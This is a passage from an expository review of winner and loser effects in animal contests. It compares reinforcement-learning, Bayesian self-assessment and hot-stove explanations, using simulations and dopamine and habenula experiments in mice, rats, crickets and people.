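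When the simulated animals evolved without either penalty, no hierarchy formed. They kept fighting, and their reproductive success was no longer related to fighting ability. An animal that submits accepts a lower rank, but if every animal refuses, the ranks stay unsettled and the model assigns them at random. With no injuries to avoid, refusing is the better choice.

In this model, winner effects depend on fighting carrying a penalty, even though the penalty also makes attacking less attractive. Without it, no animal would ever submit, so there would be no victories or defeats to generalise from.

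How much the animals fight also depends on the kind of harm fighting does. When Leimar and Bshary kept a risk of death but removed the loss of fighting ability, the evolved animals fought more overall and far more of them died. Losing fighting ability harms weak animals most, because they take more damage in each round and become weaker still, so the harm accelerates if they keep fighting. This can produce a run of defeats without any learning, so the animals had to recover before the staged contests.

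### Why a defeat can change more than a win

Penalties are one reason for the imbalance between winner and loser effects. An animal's penalty in each round of fighting falls by about 0.39 if it is half a unit stronger than its opponent, but rises by 0.65 if it is half a unit weaker.

In the simulations with interference, the starting preference for attacking evolved to between about 4 and 5.5. A preference of 5 gives a 99.3% chance of attacking, so an inexperienced animal attacks almost every time and a win can hardly make it attack more often. The learning rule's update also contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the chance of attacking. This factor is tiny at first, shrinks further as the animal succeeds, and grows as it fails.

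To see how much this matters, suppose an animal has a preference of 5, treated as a single number, and a learning rate of 50, which is close to the rate that evolved in three of the six cases. It attacks in every round and gets a prediction error of either +0.5 or −0.5 each time.

| Rounds | Chance of attacking after good rounds | Chance of attacking after bad rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
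| 2 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 23.5% |

The errors are the same size in both columns. Starting from a preference of 5, eight good rounds raise it to 5.9, while eight bad rounds lower it to −1.2, and more than half of that fall comes in the last round. Perkes and Laskowski attribute the stronger loser effects in Leimar's 2021 model to this asymmetry. The animals in that model evolve to be highly aggressive, and the more aggressive an animal already is, the less each update changes it.

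A researcher who counted attacks would see almost no difference between the animal with eight good rounds and one with no experience, but the successful animal would keep attacking for longer in a hard fight. If every round goes badly, the inexperienced animal's chance of attacking falls below 50% after eight rounds. The successful animal's takes 17 rounds to fall that far, assuming that everything it learned carries over to the new opponent. It would probably beat an equally strong but inexperienced rival because the rival would give up first.

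If only a tenth of the learning carries over, as with a generalisation factor of 0.25, the successful animal lasts nine rounds and the animal that had eight bad rounds lasts five. The inexperienced animal lasts eight, so the winner effect is small and the loser effect is larger.

This explanation depends on inexperienced animals being extremely aggressive, and it isn't clear that real ones are. Perkes and Laskowski note that young animals don't seem consistently more aggressive than older ones, though they are well known for play fighting. An animal that starts out attacking about half the time has about as much room to become more aggressive as to become less so. With small updates, the learning rule would change its aggression almost as much after a win as after a defeat.

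### The hot stove effect

The effect of a defeat can also last longer than that of a win, because an animal that stops fighting after a loss gets no further evidence that it could win. A winner that keeps fighting continues to test its belief that it can win, and will find out if its earlier success was luck.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that learners which repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. A bad first result makes the learner avoid an option, so it never gathers the experience that would correct a mistaken impression. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones as well. A learner can therefore seem averse to risk without disliking it. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but the learner then takes longer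 to abandon options that really are bad.

In a hypothetical group of 80 animals, each has a 50% chance of winning any fight and starts with the correct estimate of that chance. After a win, an animal's estimate moves 30% of the way towards 100%, and after a loss, 30% of the way towards 0%. An animal fights only while its estimate is at least 40%.

In the first round of fights, 40 animals win and raise their estimates to 65%. The other 40 lose, lower theirs to 35%, and stop fighting. Both groups' estimates are now equally far from the true 50%. The winners fight again, and since they win only half the time, their average estimate falls to 60.5% after a second fight and 57% after a third. The first-round losers are still at 35% because they haven't fought again. Ten of the original winners have also lost enough fights to stop. After three rounds, 50 of the 80 animals have stopped fighting,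 although each could win half its fights, and the average estimate across all 80 has dropped to 46%.

The first win and the first defeat changed the estimates by the same amount, so the hot stove effect doesn't require a defeat to change them more than a win does initially. It predicts that the effect of a defeat will last longer when animals are free to choose their fights. A test before any further contests would show effects of equal size.

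Fawcett and Johnstone (2010), in *Learning your own strength*, found the same kind of trap in a model of animal contests. Each animal is either strong or weak but does not know which. It updates its belief after each contest and then chooses between fighting and giving way. According to Perkes and Laskowski, individuals often get stuck giving way and learn nothing more about their strength. Young animals in the model tend to be highly aggressive, because a strong animal that discovers its strength early has more time to use the knowledge.

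An animal gets stuck more easily when giving way is all or nothing. In Perkes and Laskowski's own simulations, animals choose how much effort to put into a contest and sometimes win even when they try very little, so unlucky animals tend to recover from early defeats. Perkes and Laskowski also note that low-ranked animals in nature often do engage with dominant ones, which gives them a chance to learn that they have underestimated themselves. Actor-critic learners can also recover, because their chance of attacking never falls quite to zero, but early lock-in can make recovery very slow.

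The effect of an old defeat isn't necessarily permanent, since Lan and Hsu's killifish still responded to a rigged win a month after losing. But because the researchers arranged that win, the experiment doesn't show whether the fish would have sought out a fight they could win.

Winners can also fail to discover that they have misjudged their strength, because only rivals that resist test it properly. Smith and Dukas suggest that a winner's assertive behaviour may deter opponents. If so, a lucky winner might keep winning easily, and its overconfidence could last as long as a loser's lack of confidence.

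### Do animals learn more from losing?

The meta-analysis by Yan and colleagues gives little support to biologists' long-held assumption that loser effects are usually stronger than winner effects. Its averages for winners and losers are about equally far from an even chance. Perkes and Laskowski summarise the analysis as finding a lot of variation, with some species responding more to wins and others more to defeats, and no general bias in either direction.

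*Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* compared young pigs' first contests with their second. Against an opponent that had won its first contest, pigs that had lost their own were more likely to escalate less the second time than pigs that had won. The researchers found no matching difference in how likely pigs were to escalate more. They suggest that losing should matter more to young animals, which benefit from starting out aggressive and then cutting back as they learn how strong they are. This is only indirect evidence about the strength of each effect, because the main comparison was between winners and losers, without pigs that had neither won nor lost.

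The same paper cites experiments in which losing had more influence than winning on whether crickets escalated to physical contact. In other experiments it cites, winning had more influence on whether mangrove killifish attacked first. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* found that the result of a male's first contest had no detectable influence on his second. Only relative size predicted who won the first contest.

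This variety counts against any account in which learning from rewards always makes losing matter more than winning. It fits better with Leimar and Bshary's idea that the strength of the effects depends on what an animal can gain by competing. But losing had a larger effect than winning in their simulations, while the average across real species shows no such difference. One possible reason is that the simulated opponents had no experience and almost always attacked, so a winner could not attack much more often than they did. Another is that the simulated animals had a whole season to learn that they were weak, while many experiments give an animal only one or two rigged results. Perkes and Laskowski found that equal changes in belief can produce a stronger winner effect or a stronger loser effect, depending on the rule for turning confidence into effort.

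Leimar and Bshary propose comparing species that differ in how much reproduction depends on rank. If they are right, loser effects should be strongest where a few dominant animals take most of the contested matings but low-ranked animals can still breed without fighting. The comparison would need good data on how much low-ranked animals reproduce, and such data are scarce.

Testing the hot stove effect would require a different experiment. Researchers could give animals a rigged defeat, then let half of them choose whether to fight and put the other half through a series of contests with evenly matched opponents. If losers keep losing because they lack evidence from further fights, the animals that had to fight should recover sooner. The experiment would also need a comparison group that had the same number of contests without the initial defeat, because the extra fights could improve the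 animals' skill or tire them.

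## Could animals be updating a belief about their strength instead?

Winning a fight gives an animal evidence that it is strong, in addition to any reward, and that evidence alone could make it try harder next time. This explanation, called self-assessment, has long been popular among biologists. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a January 2026 study of hissing cockroaches, lists it as one of the two main theories of the winner effect. The other is that winners give off a signal that discourages rivals.

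Perkes and Laskowski built a simulation to find out what would happen if animals assessed their own strength. Their simulated animals revise these assessments using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities given new evidence.

### How a win raises the estimate

Each animal has a size between 1 and 100, which stands for any fixed trait that helps it win. It can judge an opponent's size fairly well but is unsure of its own. Its starting belief, or prior, about its own size is a bell curve centred on a rough guess, with a standard deviation of 20.

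Before each contest, the animal estimates its chance of winning from the two sizes, assuming for simplicity that both sides will make an effort of 0.5. It then sets its own effort equal to that chance. Effort represents the time or energy it will spend before giving up. Size and effort together make up its "wager", and the two wagers determine each side's chance of winning:

```
wager = 0.7 × (size / 100) + 0.3 × effort

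chance that the lower wager wins =
    0.5 × (lower wager / higher wager)^6.3
```

If two animals wager equally, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one wagers 80% as much as the other, it wins 12% of the time.

After the contest, the animal considers every size it might be and asks how likely the result would have been at that size. By then it knows its opponent's size and effort. After a win, the update is

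```
new probability of size x is proportional to
    old probability of size x × chance of winning at size x
```

Suppose an animal of size 50 thinks there is a 25% chance that its size is 30, a 50% chance that it is 50 and a 25% chance that it is 70, so its average estimate is 50. It meets an opponent of size 50, and both make an effort of 0.5. An animal of size 30 would win this contest 6% of the time, and an animal of size 70 would win it 89% of the time. If our animal wins, the probability that its size is 30 falls to 3%, the probability that it is 70 rises to 46%, and its average estimate rises to 58.

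The animal now believes it has a 75% chance against a new opponent of size 50, so it raises its effort from 0.5 to 0.75. It is no bigger than before, but the extra effort raises its real chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If it had lost the first contest, its estimate would have fallen to 42 and its chance of winning the next one to 17%.

This calculation does not depend on a reward. Perkes and Laskowski neither rewarded winning nor penalized fighting, yet their simulated forced-win tests produced winner and loser effects whenever both size and effort influenced the result. The only exception was when the animals knew their own size perfectly from the start.

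Perkes and Laskowski admit that this result is not very surprising, because they assumed that confidence raises effort and that effort helps an animal win. These assumptions are plausible, but they take for granted that animals want to win. Real animals might have inherited the link between confidence and effort or learned it from rewards, so the simulation does not rule out a role for reward in fighting. But it does mean that a winner effect in a species is not, by itself, evidence that wins reinforced aggression.

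In the simulation, an animal that loses and then wins ends up with a higher estimate than one that wins and then loses. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the same evidence arrives in, but here the order changes the evidence, because a defeat makes an animal try less hard and a win with little effort is stronger evidence of size. Experiments on real animals also find that recent contests matter more, but a prediction-error learner with a fixed learning rate would give recent results more weight too.

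The change in belief can also outlast any detectable winner effect. After 100 further contests, the simulated winners still overestimated their size on average, but an experiment with a moderate sample would usually fail to detect the effect on their contest results.

### Certainty and surprise

Perkes and Laskowski identify two signatures of Bayesian updating. In the certainty effect, experience weakens the winner effect, because an animal with a lot of evidence about its strength learns less from one more fight. In the discrepancy effect, a surprising win strengthens the winner effect more than an expected win does.

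The table uses the example above to illustrate both. It compares the inexperienced animal with an experienced one that has the same average estimate but is 90% sure that its size is 50. Each animal beats one opponent and then meets a new opponent of size 50. The opponents judge their own size correctly.

| Size of the beaten opponent | Chance of winning the next contest, inexperienced | Chance of winning the next contest, experienced |
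|---|---|---|
| 40 | 53% | 51% |
| 50 | 80% | 61% |
| 60 | 85% | 73% |

To test for the certainty effect, Perkes and Laskowski gave simulated animals up to 50 contests before the forced win. Wins over smaller opponents alternated with defeats by larger ones, so the animals gained experience while their average estimates of their own strength stayed similar. Animals with more experience showed weaker winner effects.

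For comparison, they simulated animals that used a simpler rule called linear updating. After a win, the animal's estimate of its size moves a tenth of the way towards 100, and after a defeat it moves a tenth of the way towards 1. An animal that thinks its size is 50 raises its estimate to 55 after any win, regardless of the opponent or how many fights it has had. These animals showed neither signature.

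Linear updating is close to a prediction-error learner, although Perkes and Laskowski did not simulate one with values and rewards. Linear updating changes the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between the result and the estimate. It shows no discrepancy effect because its predicted result does not depend on the opponent.

Chess ratings use a prediction that does take the opponent into account. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual result and the result predicted from the two players' ratings. If the multiple is 20, beating an equal earns 10 points, beating someone rated 200 points higher earns about 15, and beating someone rated 200 points lower earns about 5. This prediction-error rule produces a discrepancy effect without Bayes' rule, so evidence that surprising wins have larger effects cannot distinguish Bayesian updating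 from prediction-error learning.

With a fixed multiple there is no certainty effect, because the hundredth game counts as much as the first. But a prediction-error learner can have a learning rate that falls with experience, and chess federations often use a larger multiple for newcomers. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, calculates the rate from the learner's uncertainty. *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults* uses a simple version to model people's choices:

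```
learning rate = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise)
```

Here "uncertainty" is how unsure the learner is of its estimate, and "noise" is how much luck affects each result. If the two are equal at first and the animal's strength never changes, the learning rate is 1/2 for the first contest, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. Such a learner is both Bayesian and driven by prediction errors. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* derives it from Bayes' rule, and it uses the usual prediction-error equation with the calculated rate instead of a fixed one.

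| Learner | Does experience weaken the winner effect? | Do surprising wins strengthen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Yes | Yes |
| Linear updating | No | No |
| Prediction error, fixed learning rate | No | Yes, if it predicts from the opponent's strength |
| Prediction error, falling learning rate | Yes | Yes, if it predicts from the opponent's strength |

The answers about experience assume that earlier wins and defeats balance out. If wins outnumber defeats, a fixed-rate learner comes to expect wins and learns less from the next one, which looks like growing certainty. Linear updating can also mimic the certainty effect. When the simulated animals had met opponents of random sizes, their estimates drifted far apart and the winner effect faded.

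Perkes and Laskowski say that failing to find the certainty effect would be strong evidence against their account. That holds for their simulated animals, whose size never changes, but real animals grow, get injured and age. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* explains that when a quantity can change at varying speeds, a learner tracking it should sometimes become more uncertain again and learn faster. A fast-growing fish that has already had 50 fights might therefore have good reason to give the next result a lot of weight.

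Benincasa, Earley and Hamilton (2023) point out in *Cumulative experience influences contest investment in a social fish* that repeated contests may also teach an animal to fight better, whether it wins or loses. A test of certainty therefore also needs equally experienced animals that did not get the rigged win.

The killifish that Lan and Hsu studied had all fought the same number of rigged contests a month earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about certainty. The earlier losers reacted more strongly to a new defeat, which is as hard to explain with a simple belief account as with a simple prediction-error account, because a defeat should only confirm an earlier loser's belief that it is weak.

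### Separating belief from reinforcement

Perkes and Laskowski regard the two mechanisms as closely related. The goal of both is to predict results accurately, so a good reinforcement learner should come close to the estimate that Bayes' rule would give. They doubt that the two have large fundamental differences and expect that telling them apart will take very careful experiments. The main difference they see is that a Bayesian learner usually uses a model of how contests work to infer hidden facts, such as its own size, while a reinforcement learner doesn't need such a model.

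Asking what a win changes may be more useful than asking which formula the animal uses. An animal could use prediction errors to update an estimate of its strength, much as chess ratings are updated, without a win directly strengthening any aggressive act. In the actor-critic learners that Leimar simulated, the prediction error instead directly changes the preference for attacking. Several experiments could distinguish these possibilities.

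Researchers could vary the reward for winning while keeping the evidence about strength the same. Each animal would win a rigged fight against a similar opponent. Half would then get a large food reward and half a small one, before each met a new, matched opponent. If only beliefs about strength matter, the two groups should do equally well. If rewards strengthen the acts that came before them, the animals given the large reward should attack more.

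The food would have to be a surprise, because animals that expected it might fight harder in the first contest and learn something different when they won. The animals might also attack more in the second contest because they expected food again. Letting them all eat their fill before the second contest would reduce this problem, since a preference that the reward had already strengthened should remain even when the animal isn't hungry.

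A second experiment would vary what the animal was doing when it won. If winning reinforces behaviour, an animal that won by waiting should wait more. If winning changes the animal's belief about its strength, it should fight harder however it won. This would be easiest to test with people playing a computer game, where the program could make an opponent retreat either when the player attacks or when the player holds back. The players would then face a new opponent.

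Researchers could also give an animal new information about a rival it has already beaten, by letting it watch that rival lose to several much smaller animals. If the animal is updating a belief about its strength, it should treat its win as weaker evidence, and its winner effect should shrink. A simple actor-critic learner would not change, because it has received no new reward. The test requires a species that learns from watching others fight. Perkes and Laskowski mention such learning as a possible influence on contests but left it out of their simulations.

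Groups of equally strong animals might also help distinguish belief updating from reinforcement. In Perkes and Laskowski's simulations, groups of identical animals did not settle into stable ranks, because each animal correctly judged that it had a good chance against the others. Leimar, Dall and colleagues simulated equally matched actor-critic learners, which split into habitual hawks and doves. But those learners had to choose between fighting and giving way, while Perkes and Laskowski's animals could choose any level of effort, so the difference in results may not come from how they learned.

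### What existing experiments suggest

An experiment with people has already removed the information about ability that a win usually carries. In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) had 438 students compete in pairs matched for ability. The students typed 20-character strings backwards, and the first in each pair to win two rounds got $20. A computer drew the winner of each round at random, with each player's chance equal to their share of the strings the pair had completed. The researchers could therefore compare winners and losers who had been equally likely to win.

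In the standard version, first-round winners gained about four strings on comparable losers in the second round, and their chance of winning that round was 20 percentage points higher. In another version, chance alone would decide any third round, which removed one strategic reason for the leader to try harder. The winners' advantage in that version was 2.7 strings. The most informative version kept this change and also showed both players their first-round scores and chances of winning, so a lucky win gave them no further information about who was better. The winners' advantage fell to 0.3 strings, which was not significantly different from zero.

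The win still put the player one round away from $20, so winners should still have tried harder if rewards had strengthened effort. Their beliefs changed as self-assessment predicts. Without the scores, winning left players 13 percentage points more confident than losing did that they would outperform their opponent in the next round, but it made no difference to their confidence when they had the scores.

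This supports the belief account, but not strongly. The 95% confidence interval for the last version runs from −2.8 to 3.5 strings, so winning could have helped as much as it did when players did not see the scores. The players also faced the same opponent throughout, so this was not a winner effect in the narrow sense. The task did not involve harming anyone, either. Reinforcement might also need more than one win to visibly affect adults who already know how to type.

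*Computations Underlying Social Hierarchy Learning* (Kumaran, Banino and colleagues, 2016) studied how people learn who has more power in a group. A Bayesian model fitted participants' behaviour and brain activity better than a reinforcement learning model inspired by chess ratings. This is evidence that people can track strength in a Bayesian way, but judging rank is a different task from deciding how hard to fight.

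Some results from animals are hard to explain as simple updates to a belief about strength. Lan and Hsu cite an experiment in which California mice showed a winner effect after winning in their home cages but not after winning in unfamiliar ones. If residents usually have an advantage, winning away from home is better evidence of strength and should have had the larger effect. Perhaps winning at home is more rewarding, or perhaps the mice learn only how strong they are at home.

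*Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* cites research in which cichlid fish became more likely to win after fights that nobody had won, and olive fruit flies after recent defeats. Neither a reward for winning nor new evidence of strength easily explains these results. Tests of either account therefore need a group of animals that fight without winning, for example against their own reflection in a mirror.

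No experiment published since Perkes and Laskowski's 2025 paper appears to have separated belief from reinforcement in animal contests. A test in people could build on Smith and Dukas's *Overwatch* experiment. After the first round, researchers could tell half the winners that they had beaten a deliberately weak computer program, then see whether those players lost their advantage in the second round.

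## Do animals and people learn aggression from rewarding wins?

If prediction errors cause the winner effect, then winning must be rewarding, dopamine or a similar chemical must help animals learn to fight, and the signal after a contest must depend on what the animal expected. Experiments support each of these to some extent, but mostly in different species and with different tests. Few end with a fight between the winner and a new, matched opponent, and many therefore show only that winning makes animals more aggressive.

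### Is winning rewarding?

Researchers can test whether an animal finds an experience rewarding by giving it the experience in a particular place and seeing whether it later goes back there. Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023), in *An appetite for aggressive behavior*, did this with rats in a two-compartment arena. They first noted which compartment each rat liked less. On each of the next four days, the rat spent ten minutes there with an unfamiliar rat of the same sex that weighed about 30% less, and ten minutes alone in the other compartment. When the rats could then move freely between the two, both males and females spent more time than before in the compartment where they had met the smaller rats. They also became quicker to attack over the four days, though they didn't attack significantly more often.

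In a second group of rats, the researchers measured dopamine turnover in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Turnover is the ratio of dopamine's breakdown products to dopamine itself, a rough measure of how much dopamine cells have been releasing. It was higher in rats that had just won a fight than in rats that had just been alone, and the difference was largest in females, at about threefold. Twenty minutes before the final test, other rats received a drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors. These rats showed no preference for the side where they had fought.

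These rats got the drug after they had finished training, so the result suggests that they needed dopamine to act on the preference but leaves open whether they needed it to form one. A bigger problem is that the alternative was an empty compartment, so the rats may have liked winning, fighting, or simply having company. The turnover measurements have the same weakness.

Some lizards seem to find aggression rewarding even when they can't win. In *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Plasticity in the Form of Winner and Loser Effects*, Rieger, Fuxjager and colleagues describe an experiment in which green anoles came to prefer a place where they had behaved aggressively towards their own reflection over one where they had faced the back of the mirror. Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals work similarly, getting a reward for each attack but none for winning. Such a reward would strengthen attacking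 in both winners and losers, unless a penalty for losing outweighed it.

Animals also differ in whether they find fighting rewarding. *Habenula as a Neural Substrate for Aggressive Behavior* (Gouveia and Ibrahim, 2022) reviews experiments in which aggressive mice came to prefer a chamber where they had fought, while non-aggressive mice came to avoid it. Lowering the activity of the lateral habenula, a small brain region that suppresses dopamine cells, made mice prefer the chamber, and raising it made them avoid the chamber. The same encounter could therefore teach one mouse to attack and another to keep away, although the two kinds of mice probably also had very different fights.

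*Dopamine modulation of aggression* (Dai and Lin, 2025) describes an experiment in which aggressive mice learned to press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker opponent. They pressed less when researchers inhibited cells with D1 receptors in the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. The lever pressing is stronger evidence that fighting is rewarding than a preference for a place linked to fighting, because the mice learned a new action to get a fight.

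But an animal can find fighting rewarding and still fight more after a win for some other reason. Dai and Lin cite another experiment in which researchers altered the level of ΔFosB, a protein that influences motivation, in accumbens cells with D1 receptors. This changed how much the mice fought but not how strongly they preferred the place where they had fought. If the amount an animal fights can change separately from how rewarding it finds fighting, showing that aggression is rewarding is not enough to explain the winner effect.

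### Does dopamine teach mice to fight?

In January 2025, Dayu Lin's group at New York University published experiments in *Nature* on how dopamine's role in fighting changes with experience. NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* summarises them. The researchers raised or lowered the activity of dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the brain's dopamine. In male mice with little fighting experience, raising the activity doubled the time they spent attacking, and blocking it stopped them from fighting. Neither change affected how long experienced fighters attacked.

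According to Dai and Lin's review, the novices had fought on fewer than three days and the experts on more than eight. The group also disabled the gene for an enzyme that these cells need to make dopamine. Inexperienced males without the enzyme failed to attack consistently over eight days of encounters, while normal males became steadily more aggressive. Experts that lost the enzyme after learning to fight remained as aggressive as before.

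A stored preference for attacking would produce this pattern, since an actor-critic learner keeps its preference when the prediction errors stop. Dopamine release in the lateral septum, a region that regulates aggression, also resembled a prediction error. It was greatest on the day a mouse first attacked and became smaller as the mouse gained experience.

However, the changes in dopamine activity immediately affected how the novices fought, before they could have learned much. Dopamine therefore seems to influence an animal's readiness to attack as well as anything it learns from the result. This makes the enzyme experiment harder to interpret, because the mice without dopamine may have failed to become fighters only because they never attacked and so had no wins to learn from, even if they could still learn.

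Dai and Lin propose that dopamine in the lateral septum lets signals about other mice reach the regions that drive attack. In an inexperienced mouse, cells in the upper part of the lateral septum strongly inhibit one another, which blocks these signals. Dopamine weakens this inhibition. Repeated fighting also weakens it, so an experienced fighter can attack without dopamine's help. On this account, dopamine makes the first attacks possible but doesn't have to signal how well they turned out.

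Mahadevia, Saha and colleagues (2021) had already found support for the route through the septum. In *Dopamine promotes aggression in mice via ventral tegmental area to lateral septum projections*, they showed that activity in this pathway promotes aggression. According to Dai and Lin, the same group saw no such effect when they stimulated dopamine cells in the neighbouring substantia nigra, so not every rise in dopamine makes mice fight.

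Older drug experiments also found a difference between novices and experts. Haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks D2 receptors, made inexperienced mice slower to attack and shortened their attacks. Mice that had won 20 daily confrontations attacked as much as before, even on the drug. This suggests that repeated winning, or at least repeated fighting, leaves a lasting change that no longer depends on D2 receptors.

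Dai and Lin also cite experiments in which the D1 blocker that Börchers and colleagues used prevented the rise in aggression that follows a win. At doses that leave movement unchanged, the drug has little effect on ordinary aggression. This is the drug result most directly relevant to the winner effect, because it separates the change that winning produces from a general willingness to fight. It shows that the change depends on D1 receptors, but dopamine could be necessary for the change without carrying a prediction error.

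These results come almost entirely from males. NYU Langone Health reports that changing dopamine levels had no effect on aggression in female mice, while Dai and Lin describe the effect as limited or negative in mothers defending their young. Yet in Börchers and colleagues' study, female rats had a larger dopamine response to fighting than males did. The studies used different species and kinds of fights, so it isn't clear that they conflict.

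### Do contest results produce prediction errors?

Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core rises when a mouse attacks and wins, and falls when it loses. Dai and Lin interpret this signal as marking an experience as good or bad. A prediction error signal would also rise after wins and fall after losses, but it would rise more after a surprising win than after a routine one.

If dopamine reinforces particular actions, its timing should matter. Dai and Lin describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated dopamine release in the accumbens core while mice were losing to an aggressive opponent. The mice became more likely to fight back, and the effect was the same whether the stimulation coincided with their fighting back or with their defeat. Even if an eligibility trace blurred the timing by a few seconds, stimulation during defeat should have strengthened whatever the mouse was doing then,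 which would often have been retreating or cowering. The result fits better with dopamine making the whole encounter less unpleasant, or the mouse bolder, than with dopamine reinforcing individual actions.

The best evidence that contests produce prediction errors comes from defeats. In *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023) ranked mice in groups of four using the tube test, in which two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube and one has to back out. They then forced the top mouse in each group to lose to its cagemates by blocking the tube behind each opponent so that it couldn't back out. After ten forced defeats a day for four days, the top mice had fallen to the bottom of their groups.

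After these defeats, the mice also won fewer tube contests against mice from other cages and spent less time on a warm spot that mice compete for on an ice-cold floor. Top-ranked mice that made the same number of trips through an empty tube showed neither change. Because the researchers rigged the results and the effect carried over to contests with mice from other cages, the experiment is close to a forced-loss version of the forced-win test.

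Fan and colleagues tested whether surprise mattered by comparing the forced defeats with defeats that the mice had reason to expect. Some top-ranked mice had become used to losing to stronger mice from other cages. Another loss to the stronger mice did not make them avoid a chamber where they had spent time after the contests, but forced defeats by former subordinates did. When mice of different ranks lost to strangers, higher-ranked mice tended to show stronger avoidance afterwards. An animal used to winning would expect to win, so a loss would produce a larger negative prediction error.

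Recordings from the lateral habenula showed the same difference. Its cells became active when a former subordinate pushed the leader, but did not respond comparably to pushes from a familiar, stronger opponent. The response to pushes also shrank over the four days of forced defeats, as it should if the mice were coming to expect them, but the response at the moment of leaving the tube did not. Either the mice were slower to adjust their expectations about the final result, or that part of the signal reflected how unpleasant losing was rather than how surprising it was.

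Fan and colleagues used light to silence the habenula during the forced defeats. The mice showed fewer signs of depression afterwards, such as giving up quickly when forced to swim, but they still dropped in rank. So the habenula signal seems to have caused the depression-like state without being necessary for the drop in status, which is evidence against the idea that it taught the mice to give way.

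That doesn't rule out prediction-error learning, because the cagemates had changed as well. Each forced defeat of the leader was also a forced win for a subordinate, and silencing the leader's habenula would not have erased anything the subordinate learned. The leader may have dropped in rank partly because its rivals had become bolder. Researchers could check this by silencing the habenula during the forced defeats and then testing the former leaders against mice from other cages.

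Part of the loser effect in these mice may be a change of mood. Ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, partly restored the rank of recently defeated leaders by the next day, without any new wins to change what they had learned. It did not raise the rank of mice that had always been at the bottom. When the researchers stimulated the habenula of a high-ranked mouse during a contest, the mouse retreated more and lost. Prediction errors from a defeat could therefore set off a depressed mood, which would make the next defeat more likely.

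Winning could reverse the decline. The researchers made defeated mice win ten tube contests by stimulating part of their prefrontal cortex during each one. Most regained their rank, and their signs of depression eased. The same stimulation in the home cage had neither effect. This suggests that the mice needed the wins and not just the stimulation, although stimulating the cortex may have different effects during a contest.

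Although the habenula responds to defeat, *Lateral habenula glutamatergic neurons projecting to the dorsal raphe nucleus promote aggressive arousal in mice* (2022) links one of its output pathways to heightened aggression. A rise in habenula activity during a fight could therefore mean different things depending on which cells are active.

None of these experiments tests wins the way Fan and colleagues tested defeats. Researchers could lead some mice to expect a win and others to expect a loss, then rig a win for all of them. They could suppress the rise in dopamine for a few seconds right after the win in some mice, and apply the same suppression an hour later in others. If prediction errors cause the winner effect, it should be strongest in the mice that had expected to lose, and only the immediate suppression should remove it.

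### Prediction errors in people who attack

In people, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responds to the results of attacks in a way that resembles a prediction error. *Computations in the social brain* (Rojek-Giffin, 2021) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which 27 men played a game of attack and defence for money. Each player started a round with €10 and secretly decided how much to invest. An attacker who invested more than the defender took everything the defender had not invested. Otherwise, both kept what they had not invested. Each man made 60 decisions in each role, against randomly chosen opponents.

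The researchers used a model of strategic reasoning to calculate what the players should have expected. Players at the lowest level invest at random, and players at each higher level choose the best reply to an opponent one level below. Suppose an attacker invests €3 and thinks the defender is equally likely to invest any whole-euro amount from €0 to €10. He has a 3 in 11 chance of winning and can expect to finish the round with about €9.45. If the defender invested €1, the attacker finishes with €16, a prediction error of about +6.55. If the attack fails, he finishes with €7, an error of about −2.45.

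Activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with these errors when the men were attacking, but not when they were defending. This may be because a successful attack brings a gain, while a successful defence only avoids a loss. The evidence is modest, since the key analysis included only 23 men and the researchers devised the model after collecting the data.

More importantly, the errors did not come from learned values, because the model calculated expected outcomes from assumptions about the opponent's reasoning rather than from the results of earlier attacks. The analysis also related the errors to brain activity, not to the player's next choice. It shows that the striatum responds to unexpectedly successful attacks, but not whether this response makes a person more likely to attack in the next round.

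Smith and Dukas found an effect of randomly assigned wins but did not record the brain signals that might explain it. Some human studies have found prediction errors and others have found winner effects, but none so far has demonstrated both.

### Effects that fade within minutes

A learned preference should last until new experience changes it or the animal forgets it. In crickets, the extra aggression after a win lasts less than half an hour. In *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, Rillich and Stevenson (2011) ran tournaments between male crickets of equal weight, with the winners of each round fighting each other in the next. They varied the time between rounds and gave some crickets drugs beforehand. The table shows the median length of the fights.

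| Tournament | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes between fights | 6 s | 8 s | 11 s |
| 20 minutes between fights | 7 s | 6 s | 5 s |
| 5 minutes, dopamine receptors blocked | 3 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| 5 minutes, octopamine receptors blocked | 4 s | 5 s | 5 s |

The crickets' fights became longer and more violent as the tournament went on when rounds were 5 minutes apart, but not when they were 20 minutes apart. Selection can't explain the difference, because both tournaments eliminated losers in the same way. Rillich and Stevenson also found that winners beat inexperienced crickets in 73% of fights, but this is weaker evidence, since selection alone can produce a success rate of two-thirds.

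Blocking dopamine receptors left the effect intact, while blocking receptors for octopamine, a chemical similar to noradrenaline, removed it. This result alone isn't evidence against reward learning, because octopamine serves many of the functions in insects that dopamine serves in mammals. In honeybees, activating a single octopamine-releasing neuron can replace a sugar reward when the bee is learning about a smell.

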